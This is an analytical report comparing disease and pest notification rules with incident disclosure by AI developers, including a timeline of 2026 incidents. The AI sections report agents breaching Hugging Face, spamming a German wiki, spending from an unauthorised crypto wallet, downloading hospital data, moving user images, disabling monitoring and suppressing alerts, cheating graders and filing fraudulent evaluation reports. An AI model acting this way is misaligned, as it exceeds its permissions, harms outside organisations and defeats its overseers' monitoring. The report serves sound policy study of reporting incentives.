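# Incident disclosure by AI developers: what disease and pest reporting rules can contribute

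## How disease and pest reporting works

Incident disclosure is the practice of telling an authority, other companies or the public about an event in which a product or activity did harm, or nearly did. The practice is new in artificial intelligence (AI). An AI incident occurs when an AI system causes harm, accesses systems without authorisation, or acts outside its developer's control. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. The companies with the most to disclose are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models (Californian and New York law set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations). Legislators have only begun to write reporting duties for them. Farmers, vets, doctors and plant inspectors have had such duties for generations, and governments have rewritten the rules more than once, most thoroughly for human disease after the SARS epidemic of 2003.

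A notifiable disease or pest is one that the law requires people to report to an authority, usually on suspicion. Under any such duty, whoever sees an outbreak first is harmed by reporting it, while most of the benefit goes to other people. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* (Halliday, Daborn and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem, mainly in poorer countries. If a livestock owner reports sick animals, the authorities may destroy them and stop all movement and trade, including for the neighbours. The owner often gets no diagnosis and no help with the disease in return, so it is understandable that many people don't report.

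Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. A country that announces an outbreak risks trade embargoes, lost tourism and a damaged reputation. Halliday and colleagues cite estimated outbreak costs of $400 million for Nipah virus in Malaysia, $11 billion for mad cow disease in the United Kingdom and $50–120 billion worldwide for SARS. A hidden outbreak also costs money, so these figures overstate what a country could save by staying silent.

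Early reporting can save other people a lot of money. Foot-and-mouth disease, a fast-spreading virus of cattle, pigs and sheep, struck the United Kingdom in 2001 and again in 2007. Compensation alone came to about £1.1 billion in 2001. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 2007 outbreak, which the authorities caught early, cost only 1.5% of what eradication had cost in 2001. The comparison is rough because the two outbreaks differed in more than the speed of detection. Most of such a saving goes to taxpayers and to farmers whose animals never fall ill, and very little goes to the farmer who reports the disease.

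### One suspected case, from the farm to Paris

Suppose a dairy farmer finds several cows drooling and lame, with blisters on the mouth and feet. The cause could be foot-and-mouth disease or something harmless. The European Union's *Animal Health Law* (2016) requires the farmer, and others concerned with the animals, to notify the authority immediately if there is any reason to suspect a disease in the most serious category, which includes foot-and-mouth. Even if nobody can identify the problem, the farmer must tell a vet, who investigates, when animals die in abnormal numbers or production drops sharply for no clear reason. In Canada, Prince Edward Island's *Animal Health Regulations* also cover suspected disease, with separate provisions on what a report must contain and how soon it must be made.

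An official vet then examines the herd and takes samples. While the laboratory tests them, the farmer has to isolate the animals, none may enter or leave the farm, and the vet can hold back milk, feed or manure that might carry the virus. So the farmer starts losing money before anyone knows whether the disease is there, and sees no benefit from the loss if the test comes back negative.

The laboratory stage can be slow because a confirmed case brings heavy trade restrictions, so governments want to be almost certain before they declare one. Cameron and colleagues point out that this often means extra tests, such as growing the virus in culture, which can take considerable time. If the result is positive, the authority kills the herd (in many countries it pays compensation) and restricts movement in a zone around the farm. A country that was officially free of the disease also loses that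 status and has to earn it back, as Germany, Hungary and Slovakia had to after their outbreaks in 2025.

The state must then report the disease internationally. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the current rules in its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*. The national veterinary authority must notify WOAH within 24 hours when a listed disease appears in the country or in a zone for the first time, or returns after eradication. The same deadline applies to a new strain, the return of an eradicated strain, a sudden change in how the disease spreads or how badly it affects animals, and a case in an unusual species. The authority then sends weekly reports until the country has eradicated the disease or the situation is stable, followed by a final report. WOAH passes the notifications on to its other members.

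Compliance is poor. According to WOAH's *Transparency of Veterinary Services* (2022), 29% of notifications from 2005 to 2021 arrived within 24 hours of confirmation, 59% took between 2 and 30 days, and 11% took more than a month. These figures understate the full delay because they count from laboratory confirmation, leaving out the days or weeks between the first sick animal and the positive test.

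The Code in force requires notice "within 24 hours" of the listed events but does not say when the 24 hours start. A proposed revision, WOAH's *Notification of diseases and provision of epidemiological information* (2026), would count them expressly from confirmation. WOAH (2026) circulated this draft for comments until 3 July and kept it out of the texts for adoption in May. If members adopt it, the farmer's deadline will run from suspicion but the government's only from confirmation, and other countries will have no right to hear about anything in between. For emerging diseases, which are not on the list, the Code requires countries to notify on detection but does not set a deadline in hours.

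WOAH can do little when a country does not report an outbreak, even though reporting disease status and control measures is the one thing its standards make mandatory for members, according to its report *Implementation of WOAH standards* (WOAH, 2025). Its staff search for unreported outbreaks and ask veterinary services about them, but WOAH publishes such an event only after the country officially confirms it. Bad faith is probably a smaller part of the delay than one might think. In a WOAH-published survey of officials in Asia and the Pacific, attitudes to notification were strongly positive, and the main obstacles were diagnosis, internal decision-making and weak reporting systems. Officials have reason to describe themselves as willing, but slow paperwork and slow laboratories can cause much of the delay without anyone intending to hide anything.

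### Plant pests

A separate treaty, the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), covers plant health. Article VIII obliges each party to report the occurrence, outbreak or spread of pests that may be of immediate or potential danger. A 2002 standard, ISPM 17, sets out the details. A grower or inspector who finds an unfamiliar beetle sends it to the national plant protection organisation. The organisation identifies the beetle, checks the finding and reports it to the IPPC secretariat, neighbouring countries and trading partners. The report gives the pest's name, host plants and location, and explains the danger.

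ISPM 17 requires countries to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. Countries must also keep the time for verification to a minimum and update the report as better information comes in. The lack of a fixed deadline is understandable, since identifying an insect or a fungus may need a specialist and urgency varies greatly between pests, but it means nobody can say exactly when a country is late.

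### Human disease and the four questions

The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries and govern the reporting of human disease. The regulations also cover chemical and radiological events, so they cannot rely on a list of named diseases as WOAH's rules mostly do.

Under the Regulations, reports pass from local to national level, and then to WHO if the event is serious enough. Local health workers must be able to detect illness or death above the expected level and immediately report what they know. An intermediate level, if there is one, confirms and assesses the event. The national authority then has 48 hours to assess any urgent report. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event may constitute a public health emergency of international concern, the formal term for an outbreak that calls for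 a coordinated international response. Up to three days may therefore pass between the national authority receiving a report and notifying WHO. The earlier steps have no limit in hours and can take a long time. Halliday and colleagues cite an analysis of outbreaks reported to WHO in which, for 2009, the median delay from the start of an outbreak was 13.5 days to detection and 19 days to public communication.

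Officials use the decision instrument in Annex 2 to decide whether an event is notifiable. They must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, they answer four questions and must notify WHO if at least two of the answers are "yes".

The pneumonia cluster in Wuhan makes a good test case. On 31 December 2019 the city's health commission announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia. Applying the questions to what officials knew that day gives roughly this:

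| Question in Annex 2 | What officials knew | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Seven of the 27 patients were severely ill, from an unidentified cause | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Doctors had a cluster of cases and no name for the pathogen | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Investigators had found no clear spread between people, but the city has an international airport | Unclear |
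| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Many patients had links to one market, and SARS had led to restrictions in 2003 | Probably |

The first two answers are enough to decide. Nobody had to know whether the disease passed between people, which mattered most and would have taken longest to establish. As it happened, WHO's office in China found the city's statement on the internet, headquarters asked for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied it on 3 January.

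The fourth question makes the prospect of restrictions a reason to notify, although that prospect is also a government's strongest reason to stay silent, since a report can lead to measures such as travel bans.

Amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025, and according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page the amended text applies to 182 of the 196 parties. The marked-up version in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) makes it possible to see what moved. The 48 hours and the 24 hours stayed as they were. Three changes bear on disclosure:

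- When a country has too little information to complete the decision instrument, it "should" keep WHO advised and consult it. The old text said "may".
- When a country turns down WHO's offer to help assess an event, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries if the size of the risk justifies it. This too was a "may".
- Each country needs a National IHR Authority to coordinate the rules at home, alongside the existing contact point for WHO.

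The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and has, or is at high risk of having, three effects: wide geographical spread, overwhelmed health systems, and substantial social or economic disruption. The disease must also require rapid international action involving all parts of government. Other new provisions on funding and access to medicines and vaccines might in time give poorer countries a reason to report early. A new committee of states will oversee implementation, and the text describes its work as "non-punitive".

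A "should" is weaker than a "shall", and nobody fines a government that ignores it. The change in the second item may matter more than it seems, because a government that expects WHO to share the information anyway gains less by withholding it. Under the Regulations, WHO generally does not share a country's notification with other countries until it has declared an emergency, unless the reporting country agrees otherwise or one of a few exceptions applies. WOAH, by contrast, circulates what a country reports but does not publish an outbreak that the country has not confirmed.

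### Why the duty starts early and binds several people

The farm rules set the trigger, meaning the fact or suspicion that starts a duty to report, well before proof. If farmers, who have the most to lose, had to report only confirmed disease, they could delay reporting by delaying the test. A duty to report suspicion prevents this, but it also produces false alarms, each of which stops a farm from trading for several days. Cameron and colleagues warn that well-meant notification policies can become barriers to reporting. Presumably, a farmer who knows that suspicion alone will close the farm has a reason not to look very hard for disease.

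A rule that requires early reporting is workable only if the first report can be short. On the first day, a veterinary authority may know the disease, the place and the number of sick animals, but little about how the virus arrived. WOAH's system accepts an incomplete first report and collects the rest later. *Animal Health Situation Worldwide* (Cabezas, Tizzani and colleagues, 2026) counts 804 immediate notifications and 5,873 follow-up reports published by WOAH in 2025, or about seven follow-ups for each notification, though some concerned older events. In 1,443 of the follow-ups, the country reported that nothing had changed. Such a report takes little effort and shows other countries that the country is still monitoring the event, but the work adds up. In its comments on WOAH's draft, the United States opposed monthly reports on emerging diseases because they would add to the burden when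 there was nothing significant to report.

The duty also binds people other than the owner, and some arithmetic helps explain why. Cameron and colleagues break the detection of foot-and-mouth disease into six steps: infected animals show signs, the farmer notices, the farmer calls a vet, the vet suspects the disease and takes samples, the laboratory tests for it, and the test is positive. The chance of detecting the disease on an affected farm is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each chance is 90% (an invented figure), the chance of detection is about 53% (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). If fear of the consequences cuts the chance that the farmer calls a vet to 50%, the chance of detection falls to about 30%.

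The more farms a disease reaches, the more likely it is to be detected. If it has reached n farms and the chance of detection on each is s, the chance of detecting it on at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at 30% and five infected farms, that is about 83%. A country whose farmers are afraid to report will therefore still discover most outbreaks, but only after they have spread and become far more expensive to control.

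The law requires a vet who suspects foot-and-mouth disease, or a laboratory that finds the virus, to report it even if the owner would rather wait. This makes the later steps in reporting more reliable, but it doesn't make the farmer call the vet, and it may discourage the call because the farmer knows the vet will have to report. For a frontier developer, the people in the vet's position would be outside evaluators, cloud providers and the companies whose systems an AI has entered. The last group is the most interesting because a company can detect an intruder in its own network without the developer's permission.

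### Measures that change what reporting costs

Under a duty to report alone, the farmer still bears the loss, so health authorities combine the duty with other measures. A reporting deadline limits the time between the trigger and the first report. A safe harbor shields a party from stated legal consequences if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt and full reporting. An indemnity pays for losses that follow from reporting, such as the value of slaughtered animals, but creates some moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A protected channel lets employees or neighbours report without giving their names, or forbids retaliation against them for reporting. A concealment penalty punishes failing to report, reporting late or reporting falsely, separately from any conduct that caused the outbreak.

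The penalty depends on the detection probability, the chance that an unreported incident comes to light anyway. Halliday and colleagues doubt that sanctions can work where local authorities cannot find out who failed to report. They expect that trying to impose sanctions would damage relations with animal owners, whose cooperation the system needs.

### What a frontier developer loses by disclosing

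A developer that finds one of its models inside someone else's network is in much the same position as the farmer with the lame cows. It may be the only one that knows about the incident, or the only one that knows the cause. Other developers with similar models could check their own systems if they heard about it, but the company that tells them bears any harm from the disclosure.

Part of that burden is legal. An incident report records what the company knew and when, which a claimant in a negligence suit would otherwise find hard to prove. A regulator can open an investigation based on the report, and investors can compare it with earlier assurances about safety. Reporting quickly increases the risk, because the company understands least on the first day and opponents can later quote its mistakes as evasions. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise the company to say little and report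 late, which defeats the purpose of a short first report.

Disclosure can harm a company's reputation because customers and journalists are likely to see a company with ten disclosed incidents as more dangerous than one with none, when it may simply have looked harder. Disease surveillance has the same distortion. Halliday and colleagues mention an analysis of HealthMap, a system that gathers outbreak news from the internet. It found more reports from countries with more media outlets and better-developed public health resources, which did not necessarily have more disease. Concern for reputation gives companies the least reason to disclose near misses, because nobody outside the company would otherwise know about them.

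Disclosing an incident can also put a developer behind its rivals. To be useful to other developers, a report has to explain how the model got out and which safeguard failed, so competitors learn this without having to investigate it themselves. The engineers who investigate are not building the next model, and if the company pauses training while they work, its rivals can continue. A developer that discloses and pauses may be the only one to stop. Farmers are better off in this respect, because when the authorities close a zone around an infected farm, the neighbouring farms inside it have to stop trading too.

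## Finding out why reports are late: the AI incidents of 2026

A report can be late for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A 24-hour deadline would not have helped if nobody at a company noticed that its AI had entered someone else's network, because the 24 hours would start only once someone noticed. If managers knew and kept quiet, better monitoring would not have sped up the report. Whoever designs a reporting rule should therefore find out what caused the delay before choosing a remedy.

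Comparing five dates gives a good first idea of why a report was late: when the event happened, when someone inside the company saw the first sign, when the company recognised what had happened, when the victim or an authority heard, and when the public heard. On the dairy farm, these would be the dates of the infection, the first drooling cow, the laboratory result, the report to the authority and the announcement. The table lists the five dates for the main AI incidents of 2026. The "agents" in it are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser.

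| Incident | Event | First internal sign | Company recognises it | Victim or authority hears | Public hears | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Late May, in earlier runs | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI then found its own role |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | By 21 June, it seems | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September | A moderator, then outside researchers |
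| OpenAI agents at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | 10 September | Late September | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents on US agency websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Late September | Unknown |
| OpenAI model and hospital bed data | June | Unknown | Probably August or September | Unknown | Mid-October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model and a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | Unknown | September | Unknown | Mid-October | OpenAI |
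| OpenAI grading model and false reports | 6 October | Unknown | By 16 October | Unknown | By 16 October | OpenAI |
| Three Anthropic breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's breach or breaches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between mid-July and 26 August | Meta |
| "Over 80" losses of control at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 November | 16 November (the number only) | OpenAI |

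Most entries in the table involve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but OpenAI also keeps a public page of its incidents, and outside researchers have searched for more of them.

Very little is known about the other companies' delays. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, so the public heard about the earliest breach 91 to 120 days after it happened. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations (tests of what a model can do), which helps explain the breaches but not the delay in disclosing them. Less is known about Meta's case. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published on 26 August, Meta and Anthropic both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson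 has said that "every major AI lab" has identified the same challenge. That would include Google, but the spokesperson gave no incident or date.

Sometimes a company other than the developer finds the problem. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions a case from October in which Cohere, an AI company, said that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test. A developer may never see the first sign of a problem when someone else runs its model on their own machines.

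### Not noticed

In mid-October, OpenAI's public page listed 19 cases in which its models had taken unauthorised actions. Most happened in May or June, and the company did not find or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI added four of the 19 that week. All four dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

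In one of the 2026 incidents, most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI could have reported it. On 26 June, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September, 67 to 96 days later, and published the case in mid-October, roughly two to six weeks after that.

The evidence had existed since the day of the payment. Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, called a chain of thought, and the developer can store it. The log of the wallet case contains a passage about whether the model had permission to use the money. In the hospital case, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission, and its log contains repeated passages about whether this was ethical. A second AI model, which was grading the work, marked some of the answers wrong and others right,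 and did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, which implies that it previously monitored only some of this traffic. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August, states that the safeguards on its commercial products would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company had left those safeguards off during the tests, partly to measure what the models could do without them.

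An unnoticed incident can also lead to more incidents. Forlini cites an essay in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. If he is right, slow detection increases the number of incidents as well as delaying the reports. OpenAI found something consistent with this when it reviewed its logs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a training run in which complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent as the run went on.

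Reviewing the logs takes a long time. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* puts the data under review at about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and OpenAI expects the work to take months. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Further incidents from the spring and summer may well become known long after they happened.

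Agents can also interfere with monitoring. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites an early October report from OpenAI that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Disease reporting has no close counterpart, since a virus doesn't disable the systems used to monitor it.

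The Medicare case may belong here too. OpenAI's agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. Deschide.md's *Boţii OpenAI au intervenit neautorizat pe site-urile mai multor agenţii guvernamentale*, which draws on the BBC, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public and said the agents had opened non-public files. If OpenAI discovered the case in late August or September while reviewing old logs, the company didn't know about it for most of that time. The delay is much worse if somebody at OpenAI knew in June.

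The Medicare and hospital cases could overlap. OpenAI has not named the government whose hospital data its model took, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint refers to several Australian government websites that OpenAI's models entered in June. A count of the table's rows may therefore include the same event twice.

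The delay was much shorter in one recent case. On 6 October a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, and OpenAI had published the case by 16 October. This doesn't show that the wider monitoring works, because an October incident can be on a list in mid-October only if the company found it quickly. Any that took longer to find would still be missing. Epidemiologists have to correct for the same effect when they estimate reporting delays during an epidemic. A fair comparison with June would have to wait several months, until October incidents that took longer to find could also be listed.

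### Noticed but not understood

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into it in July, but OpenAI's own staff had seen signs of trouble well before then. Its technical report gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using a software server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
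- On 5 July, after an outage, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of that server. They took it offline, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
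- On 19 July, another alert started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

The length of the delay depends heavily on which sign one counts from, so the choice of starting date can favour the company or its critics. OpenAI recognised the incident 55 days after 26 May, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, 15 days after the alert of 5 July and one day after the alert of 19 July.

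In May, OpenAI's team saw something closer to a near miss, and it came from earlier runs, so it would be unfair to say that the company knew then about the July attack. Its response to the alert of 27 June is harder to excuse. Two weeks before the attack, responders had identified both the evaluation and the message board, but the company let the run continue.

OpenAI's explanation is that nobody had yet understood what these signs meant. It says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had found a message board on the same server eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. So part of the delay came from poor communication inside the company. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

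In the end OpenAI needed the victim's help. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the point at which OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. Each company had part of the evidence, but they had not made the connection when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, on 17 July by OpenAI's account or 16 July by Willison's.

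Hugging Face reported much sooner, with much less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the attack ended. The company did not know which model was responsible and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, but it warned its users to replace their access tokens and informed the police. Disclosure is easier for a victim, but the notice shows that a first report can be useful before there is a full explanation.

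OpenAI was on time by the standard that WOAH proposes for animal disease, which counts from confirmation. It told the victim, Hugging Face, on the day it recognised the incident, and the public a day later. But it told Hugging Face nine days after the attack began, or about ten according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A deadline counted from recognition would have prevented almost none of this delay.

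### Understood but not passed on

The German wiki DSEwiki is the most likely case of a company knowing about an incident and not disclosing it. The site was for software developers and had received about 20 edits in ten years. According to Willison, agents began posting there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed on 2 June and started to clean up what looked like spam. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the wiki received about 13,000 edits over the following week.

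According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the wiki the way a person would on 21 June. The edits stopped the next day. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later.

Reports of its size differ because some count only the posts on DSEwiki and others include posts on other sites. The researchers found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and about 18,000 in all.

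If the visitors of 21 June were OpenAI staff who understood what they were looking at, the company kept the matter from the public for 75 days, until others revealed it. The edits stopped a day later, which suggests but doesn't prove that somebody at OpenAI intervened. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* notes that two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI had learned about the wiki weeks before the report. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reports that the company stayed quiet for weeks.

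OpenAI's explanation was that it had classified the episode as misalignment, the industry's word for a model doing something its developer did not want, and had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". It published such findings in research papers and in the documents that accompany new models, and the wiki looked to the company like another example of behaviour it had already described there. It classified the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident, so it followed the usual procedure for those. OpenAI added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment found in training or testing.

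OpenAI acted quickly when a matter counted as security, which gives this explanation some support. On 6 July, one day after finding agents in control of its software server, it told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. The public heard nothing about the agents until late July. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting software flaws, but there was none for reporting what an agent had done with one. However, a company chooses its own categories, and "research" is a convenient one for an embarrassing event because it carries no deadline.

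Outsiders kept finding sites after OpenAI's acknowledgement. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that independent researchers had identified several more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without authorisation. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a group of volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to a particular company. OpenAI had by then acknowledged only the German wiki.

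By late September OpenAI was disclosing more. It said its agents had sought information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Census Bureau and Department of Education, and in some cases had tried to get around a site's security measures. It also reported at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. These users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company admitted that this was not an appropriate use of the data.

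Some of the remaining silence is at the victims' request. OpenAI says many affected organisations asked it not to publish details, and it lets each decide whether and when to go public. The Australian government knew about the Medicare case on 10 September but announced it only later that month. OpenAI also expects some organisations to conclude that nothing worrying happened, for instance because the information was meant to be public. Those organisations would have little reason to announce anything, so a rule that relied on victims to inform the public would miss these cases.

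The largest count of incidents comes from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS, the state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta has used looser wording, calling the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents".

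Comparing the admission with OpenAI's public page gives a rough idea of the gap. If both covered the same kind of event, at least 61 of the 80 cases, or about three quarters, would have been missing from the page in mid-October. But they may well cover different kinds, since a loss of control could mean anything from a brief connection to the internet to a break-in. The page may also have grown since then, and the 80 cases have no public dates. According to The Vanguard USA, the attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

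### Whether anyone hid anything

For most of the June incidents, ignorance is a more likely explanation for the late reports than concealment. A company that wanted to hide a payment from a stranger's wallet would be unlikely to publish it on its own website after finding out, although pressure from investigators and journalists may have encouraged it to do so. The wiki incident is different because the company apparently knew about it and others made it public.

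It is disputed whether anyone decided to keep the wiki secret. OpenAI told Gizmodo that claims its lawyers had discouraged an investigation were false. It added that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their findings before publication. Gizmodo asked whether OpenAI had known about the incident before Reuters contacted it, but had received no reply when it published its article.

California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI misled the public about safety, obstructed the state's inquiries and discouraged employees from speaking up. No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem common to the industry. It says it has published a detailed account, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

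The independent account cannot settle the question of intent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the observation in May, the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, and the days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. The reviewers were also studying the agents' behaviour, not the intentions of OpenAI's staff. METR (2026) records that the first data it received was incomplete, and that OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August after the reviewers pointed this out. METR thanked the company for its willingness to share.

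Staff who did not report an incident may not have broken any law either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that state reporting laws may not have covered even the attack on Hugging Face. If so, staff who said nothing about a lesser event may simply have believed they had no duty to report it.

The timing of the other companies' disclosures is just as ambiguous. Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta made its disclosure in the same period. The news may have led both companies to search their own logs, which would be a good example of one developer's report helping others. Or they may already have known about their breaches and found it easier to disclose them after a rival had done so. We can't tell which without knowing when each company first recognised its own breach, and those dates are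 unknown.

OpenAI's explanations are plausible and resemble those that officials gave in WOAH's survey, but both may flatter the people who gave them. The table is also biased in developers' favor because it includes only incidents that became public, so it can't show how many, if any, developers have concealed.

OpenAI's internal messages from 21 June to 4 September would be better evidence about the wiki, because they could show who knew about it, what they thought it was and who decided not to tell anyone outside the company. California has demanded documents from OpenAI. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the complaint, the state has so far received mostly material that was already public and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

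## Calculating when reporting pays

A company that knows about an incident can report it, or it can say nothing and hope that nobody else finds out. A short formula compares the two choices. Reporting pays when:

R − B < q(H + S)

R is what the company loses by reporting, including lawsuits, departing customers and lost time, and B is any payment it gets for reporting. The right-hand side is the average cost of not reporting. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the incident comes to light anyway. If it does, the company loses H, the cost of exposure, and pays S, the concealment penalty. H is usually larger than R, because a company that others expose faces much the same lawsuits and also looks dishonest.

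Rearranging the formula shows that the penalty S must exceed (R − B)/q − H to make reporting cheaper than silence. As an invented example, suppose R is $100 million, B is zero, H is $120 million and q is 0.3. Without a penalty, saying nothing costs the company an average of 0.3 × $120 million = $36 million, while reporting costs $100 million, so the company has no financial reason to report.

| Case | R | q | S must exceed |
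|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.3 | 213 |
| A safe harbor makes reporting cheaper | 60 | 0.3 | 80 |
| Outsiders detect more incidents | 100 | 0.6 | 47 |
| Both changes | 60 | 0.6 | No penalty needed |

Cutting the cost of reporting by 40 lowers the necessary penalty by 133, because a company that reports always bears that cost, while one that doesn't report pays the penalty only three times in ten. A payment of 40 has the same effect if only companies that report receive it. If a company that gets caught also receives the 40, the penalty S must exceed 120 instead of 80.

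The necessary penalty becomes very large when detection is unlikely. At q = 0.05, which may be too high an estimate for a near miss inside a company's own test network, S would have to exceed 1,880. A small developer would go bankrupt before it paid that much, so raising the penalty past some point would not deter it further.

The formula treats the company as a single person who is indifferent to risk. A company that fears ruin would report at a lower penalty than the formula gives. But the managers who decide whether to report may expect to leave before an unreported incident is discovered, which would make q lower for them than for the company.

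This analysis is useful only if reporters respond to incentives, and there is some evidence that governments do. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) examined 54 African countries' meningitis reports to WHO between 1966 and 2002. From 1988, vaccination requirements for pilgrims to Mecca gave governments a reason not to report outbreaks. From 1996, a new arrangement to provide vaccines gave them a reason to report. The researchers found that reporting fell after 1988, especially in countries that had earlier reported relatively few cases, and rose after 1996 in countries that had not reported outbreaks before. The fall is weaker evidence than the rise, since vaccinating pilgrims may also have prevented some outbreaks.

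*Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, also found evidence of unwillingness to report. This is a useful check on WOAH's survey, in which officials described their own attitudes.

### Whether to punish the incident too

A legislature can fine a company for the incident itself as well as for hiding it. Suppose it charges a fine of 50 for the incident whether or not the company reports it. R rises to 150 and H to 170, and the concealment penalty has to exceed 330 instead of 213. The fine therefore makes concealment more attractive, which is the best argument for waiving it when a company reports. But a developer that pays no fine for the incidents it reports has less reason to prevent them.

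Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how to encourage reporting without weakening deterrence. In their model, people can gain from an act that harms others. An authority examines some of them at random and fines anyone it catches. People who confess pay a smaller amount and are not examined. If that amount equals the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, confessing costs no more on average than keeping quiet. The act is as expensive as before, so just as many people refrain from it. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to examine anyone who has confessed.

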